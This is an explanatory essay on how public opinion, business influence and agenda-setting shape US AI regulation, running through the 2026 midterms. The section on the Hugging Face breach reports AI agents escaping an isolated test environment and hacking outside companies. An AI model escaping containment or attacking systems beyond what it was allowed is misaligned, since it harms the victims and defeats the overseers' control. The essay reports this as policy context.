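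If politicians respond, policy moves by some fraction of R. Suppose that strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 100, the public wants 70, and current law is at 50, so R, the gap between them, is 20. If politicians close 0.3 of the gap in each round of lawmaking, policy moves up by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to 56, and R falls to 14. In the next round, policy moves up by only 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, and R falls to 9.8. The public's demand for more regulation is now about half what it was, although its preferred level is still 70.

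Higher salience raises the response rate, because politicians who expect voters to punish inaction have more reason to close the gap quickly. The table shows how much of the original 20-point gap remains at three response rates.

| Response rate | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

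These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure P* and P for AI regulation on a common scale. The evidence for the pattern comes mostly from government budgets, where researchers can measure spending. *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien's study of three Western democracies, found that governments were more likely to respond to public opinion on salient issues.

Wlezien's 1995 article tests the other half of the model, whether the public notices what the government does and adjusts its demands. He used annual surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various programs. Subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share gives net support for more spending. Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% rise in inflation-adjusted defense appropriations reduced net support for more defense spending by about 2.7 percentage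 points. The estimate controls for Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, which made them want more defense spending. It is based on only 15 yearly observations, but it held up when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest budget increases.

Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI has the same form. The answers show that people want more regulation than they think they have (R), but not how much they want (P*). If Congress passed a strong law, the "too little" share should fall even if everyone's ideal stayed the same. An industry lobbyist could describe that fall as a backlash against regulation, when it would mean that voters had received some of the regulation they wanted.

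The share will fall only if people notice the law. Wlezien found that people reacted to the total budget for social programs but, with the possible exception of welfare, not to spending on each program. Their reaction to the total, about 0.18 points of net support for each 1% rise, was also far weaker than their reaction to defense spending. People get much of their information about policy changes from news coverage, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview with Soroka and Wlezien. This creates a risk for people who want strict AI rules, because a weak law with a famous name and a signing ceremony could reduce public demand more than a strong rule that an agency issues with little publicity.

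Laws at another level of government can have a similar effect. Research on federal systems finds that people adjust what they demand of one government in response to what another has done, so state legislation could reduce the pressure on Congress.

Demand can also stay high while governments act. In the worked example, suppose that frightening new AI systems raise P* by 6 points in every round. Policy still moves by 0.3 × 20 = 6, but the public's target moves by the same amount, so R stays at 20. A steady majority answering "too little" could therefore mean that lawmakers are ignoring the public, or that they are responding but the public's target is rising just as fast. Telling the two apart requires looking at the laws as well as the polls.

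### The case that ordinary opinion counts for little

The best-known challenge to the view that governments respond to public opinion is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They studied 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that pollsters asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter as a stand-in for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

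A single statistical model then estimated the effect of each of the three influences with the other two held constant. Support from the affluent and from interest groups, especially business groups, made adoption more likely, but support from the average citizen made almost no difference. A proposal that one in five affluent people favored had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% for one that four in five favored.

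Gilens and Page claim that people with middle incomes have little or no *independent* influence, not that they seldom get what they want. People with middle and high incomes agree on most things, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still please those with middle incomes much of the time. Whether they had any influence of their own would show only when the two groups disagreed.

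Critics have challenged the finding. Bashir (2015) noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in which proposals succeeded, though a weak model can still identify a real influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and counted only 185 proposals on which majorities of the affluent and the middle took opposite sides. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. Gilens and Page replied that a simple count of wins treats a two-point disagreement like a thirty-point one. Gilens's main objection, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), is that people who get what they want only because the powerful happen to agree don't have power themselves.

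Enns made a more fundamental criticism in May 2026, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had earlier dealt with the overlap in opinion between rich and poor by keeping only proposals on which they differed by more than ten percentage points. Among those 723 proposals, policy appeared to follow the preferences of the affluent but not those of the poor. Enns argues that this selection creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined.

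In an invented example, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, for whatever reason. But within each type of proposal, 20 more points of support among the poor raise the chance of passing by 8 points.

| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 30% | 40% |
| Affluent like it more | 50% | 48% |
| Poor like it more | 50% | 32% |
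| Poor like it more | 70% | 40% |

A line through all four points is flat, so an analyst who didn't separate the two types would conclude that the opinions of the poor had no effect, although they affect every proposal in the table. Combining the types also makes the affluent look more influential than they are, because the proposals they prefer also pass more often.

To test whether this could explain the real result, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, with a true effect of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. When Enns accounted for the higher passage rate of proposals the affluent preferred in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

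This doesn't prove that the two groups have equal influence. In further simulations where policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still found an apparent effect for the poor, because the groups' opinions are so similar. The 2014 article used a different model that kept all 1,779 proposals, so it avoids the Simpson's paradox caused by dropping cases. Enns criticizes that model because its results depend on an assumption about survey error that nobody can check. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows.

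Enns estimates that going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the general public in the data multiplied the odds of a policy's adoption by about 22. The equivalent change multiplied the odds by about 11 for business groups and 3 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. Enns co-founded the polling company Verasight, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that public opinion matters, but Cornell staff verified that his data and code reproduce the results.

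The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that the political conclusion had changed much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), he pointed out that proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do, which sounds like an advantage for the affluent. Enns replied that in 1986 only 17% of the affluent supported cutting Medicare by $700 million, but just 6% of the poor did, so the cut was the kind of proposal that passes more often. It is hard to call that an advantage for the affluent, since 83% of them did not support the cut.

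Neither side can show how much influence the truly rich have on policy. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such a family can't finance a super PAC, and the data end in 2002, years before super PACs existed. The results on business groups are therefore more relevant to AI than the results on income. The business group results suggest that companies have substantial influence, but they no longer support the claim that the public has none.

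### When nobody is watching

Business influence also varies with how many people are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers (in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under both left-wing and right-wing governments. Few voters cared about the subject, so politicians had little to gain by mastering it and tended to defer to the managers, who knew it best.

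Executive pay was different because ordinary people had opinions about it and newspapers covered it, which gave politicians a reason to oppose the managers. The companies still had their money and lobbyists, but their expertise counted for less when politicians could win votes by ignoring it.

Culpepper chose a few countries and one main issue, so his account is better evidence of how business wins than of how often it does. It also does not cover what happens once public attention moves on. A legislature may pass a popular law but let an agency decide which companies the law covers and what counts as a violation. Few journalists follow agency proceedings, and companies can afford to send staff to all of them. Officials may also rely on the industry's advice on technical subjects such as auditing AI models.

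Attention can also help a minority prevail over a majority. If 70% of voters mildly favor a rule and 10% will vote against anyone who supports it, a politician may win more votes by siding with the 10%. The political scientist Seth Hill calls the losing side in such cases a "frustrated majority". A poll that reports only which side people take will not show this risk.

### What politicians think voters want

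Politicians who want to follow public opinion have to know what it is. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislative politicians what share of their constituents supported policies on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates of district opinion from large surveys. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. In the 2012 survey, conservative politicians overestimated support for conservative positions by about 20 percentage points.

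Broockman and Skovron also compared politicians from opposing parties in the same district. Republicans still gave more conservative estimates of the same voters' views, so differences between districts can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were more likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly legislators of their own party.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked similar questions of senior staff in Congress in 2016. About 100 staff, roughly a tenth of those invited, estimated their constituents' views on five issues, including carbon emissions and background checks for gun buyers. On background checks, 92% underestimated support. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information tended to make larger errors. Those groups may have misled them, or staff who already misjudged the public may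 have preferred to meet such groups. Because the response rate was low, the staff who answered may not be typical.

The politicians may have been less wrong than these studies imply. In polls, well over 80% of Americans supported background checks for gun sales. When the measure went on the ballot in November 2016, after campaigns on both sides, Nevada voters approved it by less than one percentage point and Maine voters rejected it. A politician who discounts an 80% poll result may be reasonably forecasting how people would vote. Politicians could easily justify discounting polls on AI rules in a similar way, given how much the wording of a question changes the answers.

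None of these studies asked about AI, and the same conservative bias may not apply to it. AI regulation doesn't divide the parties as guns do, so the errors could go in either direction, depending on who contacts the office. A staff member who meets mostly with AI companies might underestimate support for regulation. One who gets many calls about a proposed data center might judge the level of concern correctly but misunderstand its cause. Politicians tend to estimate opinion more accurately on issues that voters care about, so these errors should shrink if voters come to care more about AI.

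### How an issue reaches the top of the agenda

The thermostatic model describes how far policy moves in response to the public's wishes, but governments face far more problems than they have time to address. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how they choose among them, using 247 interviews with people in and around federal health and transportation policy. He describes three mostly independent processes, which he calls streams.

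- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, because of a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing program.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that look unworkable or unaffordable, often over many years.
- In the political stream, elections, campaigns by interest groups and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to do.

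A major law becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, in what Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows open suddenly and don't last long, so specialists rarely have time to invent a solution after one opens. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has officials' attention. In this account, public opinion mainly makes politicians willing to act and has much less effect on which proposal they adopt.

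Kingdon's theory is hard to test because, after a law passes, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood, and conclude that a policy window was open. It is more useful for identifying what is missing before a law passes. For example, the public may support action on a recognized problem, but there may be no bill that specialists consider workable.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines disasters that create opportunities for policy change. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, is concentrated in a place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because an industry normally learns about its own accidents first, which gives it time to prepare an explanation.

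The Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled millions of gallons of oil. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 15 years without agreeing on a law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the accident. Environmental groups and draft bills already existed, and pictures of oil-covered birds made the oil companies' position hard to defend.

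Other disasters that Birkland studied had less effect. Hurricanes bring relief money, but few organized groups campaign for measures that would limit the damage from the next one. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power already had fixed positions and interpreted the accident to fit them. An event therefore affects policy most when one organized side is ready to use it and the other can't easily explain it away.

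Agenda-setting also means that the response rate in the thermostatic model may not be constant. A constant rate of 0.3 would produce a series of shrinking steps, but Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that real budgets change very little in most years and occasionally make enormous jumps. The rate may be close to zero for years while an issue is off the agenda, then rise sharply for a few months. The average over a decade could still be 0.3, but a campaigner who expected steady progress would badly overestimate change in the quiet years and underestimate it in the busy ones.

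### What to expect for AI

AI regulation has broad support and fairly little division between the parties. Low party division makes it easier to assemble a majority in Congress, but it also weakens the electoral threat behind public demand, since voters can't punish a candidate for opposing AI rules if the other candidate opposes them too. The theories' predictions depend on how much weight voters give to AI, which is uncertain.

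| Theory | If few voters give AI much weight | If many do |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slow movement toward stricter rules, with demand staying high | Faster movement, then falling demand for more |
| Elite and business influence | Rules pass where business groups want or tolerate them | Much the same |
| Quiet politics | AI companies largely shape the rules | Companies lose on the main provisions but recover ground in the details |
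| Agenda-setting | Little happens, despite favorable polls | A major law can follow an incident if a workable bill is ready |

The predictions about business depend on whether companies are united. AI developers may oppose a rule that insurers, banks or other customers want. Gilens and Page's measure subtracts the groups against a proposal from those in favor, so divided industries partly cancel out, and even their model then allows for regulation that the largest AI companies dislike. Such regulation is much less likely if AI developers can persuade the rest of business that strict rules would hurt everyone.

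Most events would fit several of these theories. If Congress passed a mild law that the leading AI companies supported, either public opinion or business control could explain it. A strict law passed despite their united opposition would be much better evidence that opinion matters, especially if no disaster had prompted it. If a serious incident led to months of hearings but no law, the likely causes would be the lack of a workable bill or successful industry resistance, and more public concern would not fix either.

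## AI laws and the 2026 elections

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives narrowly passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which contained a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Public opinion may have influenced the vote, since most Americans want AI regulated, but governors and child-safety groups were also urging senators to remove the ban, and some senators were worried about their states' internet grants.

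### The ten-year ban on state laws

AI companies feared that a different set of rules in each state would slow them down. Republican leaders put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. That procedure mostly limits a bill to taxing and spending, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also saw a risk to popular internet grants, and some thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping.

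Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the decisive senator. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. Then she dropped the deal, telling MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to delete the ban, and Cruz eventually voted for the amendment too. He conceded that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

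The Senate was probably more divided over the ban than the final count suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats wanted the ban gone, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once senators could see that the amendment would pass, those who had liked the ban had little reason to vote publicly to keep it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina did. Two days earlier, he had said that he would not run again and that this left him free to vote as he saw fit, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Retirement alone may not explain his vote, because Mitch McConnell was also retiring and voted to remove the ban.

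Opponents of the ban could cite polls. On May 29, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights released a poll that reported strong opposition in both parties (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025)). In a YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, commissioned by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 18% supported the ban, 55% opposed it and 27% were unsure. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies were both campaigning against the ban. A university poll from April 2025 by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, which is closer to neutral, found that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 54% of Republicans. Their article came out after the vote, so it is better evidence of public opinion than of what senators had read.

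Public opinion can't explain the result by itself, because it had hardly any time to change. The Senate rejected the ban within six weeks of the House passing it, and the Institute for Family Studies says Americans were unaware of the ban when the House voted. During those weeks, organized opponents learned of the ban. News From The States describes it steadily losing support among state officials, lawmakers and advocacy groups. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it publicly, along with attorneys general and state legislators from both parties. These officials stood to lose authority as well as money, and governors can usually speak directly to senators of their own party.

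Public opinion probably played a supporting role in the Senate's vote against the ban. Polls showed senators that they could oppose it at little risk, and the governors and child-safety groups gave them reasons to do so. Nobody knows whether the governors would have won if the public had liked the ban. The vote is also weak evidence of concern about AI escaping human control, since opponents mostly raised other issues. Cantwell, for example, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

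### The executive order and the state frontier laws

In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Institute for Family Studies repeated its survey with a question about the new plan and got nearly the same answers, with 57% opposed and 19% in support. Republicans were openly split, as Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, objected on grounds of states' rights, which had little to do with AI. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

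Trump then signed an executive order in December. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), it told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband money for states that had them, and other agencies to consider withholding grants. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, which removed one of the arguments that had helped defeat the ban in the Senate. Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) quotes the order's argument that American dominance in AI depends on a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

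An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal state laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed this out at once and promised to keep regulating. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force to sue states, but the Commerce Department's list of offending laws and two related projects at other agencies had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House published a four-page framework recommending that Congress preempt state laws, but the framework did not itself preempt any.

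Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, days after Trump's order, has similar requirements and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

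These laws show that public demand can produce binding rules, at least in states where Democrats run the government, but companies won concessions on the details. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Scott Wiener in 2024, and Wiener's later bill, SB 53, left out the provisions that developers had fought hardest. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

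### A floor or a ceiling

The next attempt at preemption offered nationwide rules in return. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Similar rules would apply nationwide, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.

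The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of property damage. They would also have to report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

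A federal law of this kind can set minimum requirements that states may exceed (a floor) or prevent states from going further (a ceiling). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the existing floor into a ceiling. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

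There is also a serious case for the draft. A model developed in California is the same when someone uses it in Ohio, so national rules make sense, and most states have no frontier law that the draft would have displaced. Its opponents were giving up audits for developers everywhere to keep the right of a few states to go further. They were betting that states would need to respond quickly to new dangers and that Congress, having passed one law, would be slow to pass another.

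The same month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that after the midterms Trahan began rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill would then set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. This is one of the clearest signs of the election changing the content of a bill. Obernolte had not accepted the change by early December, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

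### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents using two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped from their isolated computing environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

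The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, it suggested that worse could follow, and OpenAI had little time to prepare an explanation because the victim had already disclosed it. But it affected computer systems rather than a town or a coastline, and it produced no images like those of oil-covered birds in Alaska.

The White House had started to act on AI before the breach, so the breach does not fully explain what came next. In early June, Trump had signed an order asking frontier developers to voluntarily submit models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The administration had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Two days before Hugging Face's disclosure, the White House announced a clearinghouse for security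 flaws that AI discovers.

Congress responded quickly, at least with proposals. On July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. He must have had most of the text ready. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. These lawmakers acted much like the "policy entrepreneurs" John Kingdon described, who prepare proposals in advance and wait for an event that draws attention to the problem.

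None of these bills became law before the elections. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Around the end of the month, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, 2026). Members of Congress then went home to campaign.

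An approaching election can stop a bill even when nearly everyone claims to want it. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which asked state regulators to consider making data center companies pay for the power infrastructure they need, passed the House by 417 to 3. In the Senate it got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to proceed, because all but four Democrats voted against it (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it toothless because no company would have to comply, which was a fair criticism of the text. But the senator leading the push for it was Jon Husted, a Republican in a close race in Ohio, and the Democrats did not want to give him a success a few weeks before the election.

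OpenAI acted before any legislature did. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it took a two-week break from the training that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to do this or stopped it from resuming.

The White House accord followed on September 29. Besides the audits described earlier, the six companies promised internal controls and a board committee to oversee safety. The audits resemble those in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, but the accord has no fines and no court can enforce it. The breach probably helped bring it about, as did calls that month from the heads of AI companies for a slower pace and an election five weeks away in which Trump's party was in trouble over data centers. The accord let Trump respond to public worry while still opposing binding rules.

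The breach had not led to a new federal law by early December, but it may be too soon to conclude that it failed as a focusing event. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and fewer than five months had passed since the breach. But the members of Congress who wanted an AI safety law still disagreed about preemption and other issues.

### What the super PACs bought

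Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, opposed each other on AI regulation in the midterms. Both got most of their money from the technology industry. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules and opposed overriding the states. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit.

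| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

One of the two uncalled races was for a Senate seat in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, counted the seat as a Democratic win in a November 19 letter. That leaves Leading the Future with 41 or 42 winners.

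Leading the Future, which opposed strict rules, had a much better record, but most of its candidates were likely to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and the other eight had even odds. Without outside help, the expected number of winners would be 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42. This split is invented, but it shows that a group could have a record like Leading the Future's even if its money made no difference.

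HR NEWS (2026), summarizing The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, reports that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Of the $7.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on the general election, 31% went to competitive seats. A group may sensibly back a sure winner to be on good terms with a future member of Congress, but that candidate's victory doesn't show whether the group can influence voters.

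Public First's record is also hard to interpret. It backed candidates from both parties in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so the national mood helped its Democrats and hurt its Republicans. Its lower win rate could mean that its support was less effective or that it took on harder races. Measuring either group's effect would require comparing its candidates with similar ones who got no money.

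The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. The network spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, according to differing counts. With 85% of the vote counted, Bores had 35% and the winner, Micah Lasher, had 39.1%. Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring incumbent all backed Lasher, and a super PAC funded by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Bores's four-point loss to the party establishment's candidate is weak evidence that New York Democrats had turned against AI rules.

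Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. He was far from the front of the field when they began, and Weigel thought in November 2025 that they had boosted his campaign. Bores's defeat also hurt the network. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

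*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, in the last weeks of her campaign. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who ran on online protections for children and phone-free schools, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Carson, who also helps lead Public First, took this as proof that supporting data centers can't save a candidate. But the super PAC spent the money because the seat already looked vulnerable, so Graham had a good chance of losing anyway. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas, and AI is unlikely to explain all three wins.

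AI groups' spending was small compared with other spending on the elections. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. About half of Musk's money supported Republicans in Texas, who still lost nearly every statewide race, so a few million dollars from an AI group was unlikely to have much effect in a general election. It could have more effect in a primary, where turnout is low and voters can't choose by party.

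A super PAC can still influence politicians without changing any election result, if they are afraid of becoming its next target. Leading the Future was built to do this, on a model that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. By November, however, politicians seemed more afraid of voters than of the super PAC. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, was calling for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida with more than $2 million of its support, came out in favor of the kind of state rules its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Jacquez campaigns for regulation and so has an interest in saying this, but the behavior of these two candidates fits his prediction.

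### How much AI counted on Election Day

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Several accounts describe the 56% as the share moved by "AI and data centers", which sounds like a broader concern. The difference matters because people who dislike data centers mostly mention water, noise and power bills.

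Exit polls tend to inflate the importance of the issues they name. Voters could call any number of issues crucial, and most had just seen a campaign full of advertisements about data centers. The economy, gas prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. HR NEWS notes that other polls still found AI low among the issues that decide votes, and AI did not stand out in Americans' answers to Gallup's open-ended question in 2025.

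The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A voter angry about rising prices may blame a data center for the electricity bill, and would then truthfully answer "the economy" to one question and "major factor" to the other. In that case, AI had become part of the debate about the cost of living, and a candidate could win by promising cheaper power without mentioning the testing of frontier models.

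There is suggestive evidence that opposition to data centers may have moved some votes. A survey reported in Talking Points Memo in August found that opponents of local data centers favored the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people also adopt opinions from the party they already prefer, and a single survey can't show which came first. The CBS News (2026) exit polls point to several other reasons for the Democratic victory. Most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that the war with Iran was a mistake, and those who felt worse off than two years earlier voted Democratic.

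Some Republicans changed their position and lost anyway. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the center of AI development, then announced a halt to new data center permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the halt existed in name only, and she won. Voters may not have believed Abbott, or they may have voted on other issues.

The direct votes on data centers are clearer evidence of public opinion than candidate elections, because the measures had no candidate or party label attached. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centers. Support held up at the ballot, whereas support for gun background checks had been much lower there than in polls. These results don't show how a measure on audits or model testing would do.

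Politicians will act on their own reading of the result, even if it is wrong. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, joked that Congress would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." If other Republicans agree, Trump's most frequent argument against regulation has become less useful to his party.

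### What the new Congress has promised

AI became an issue in the Democrats' leadership contest. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement for majority leader and asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of AI models. He also wanted them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and setting up a special Senate committee on AI.

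Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the challenger, promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), he wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading developers and liability for companies when models they use only internally cause harm. Such liability would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased prototype. Schumer, the incumbent, gave less detail. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that his spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" and an ambitious agenda for January.

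Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on December 1, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*. The contest was mostly about Schumer's record, and the two men agree on most issues, so the result was not a defeat for AI rules. Still, Van Hollen's detailed plan on AI was not enough to win over most Democratic senators, who voted in secret and had committee posts to think about.

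The new Congress will have many proposals to choose from. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes all the proposals below except the safety board, which IBTimes UK describes.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), with Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
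| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers able to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make operators and developers liable when AI agents hack |
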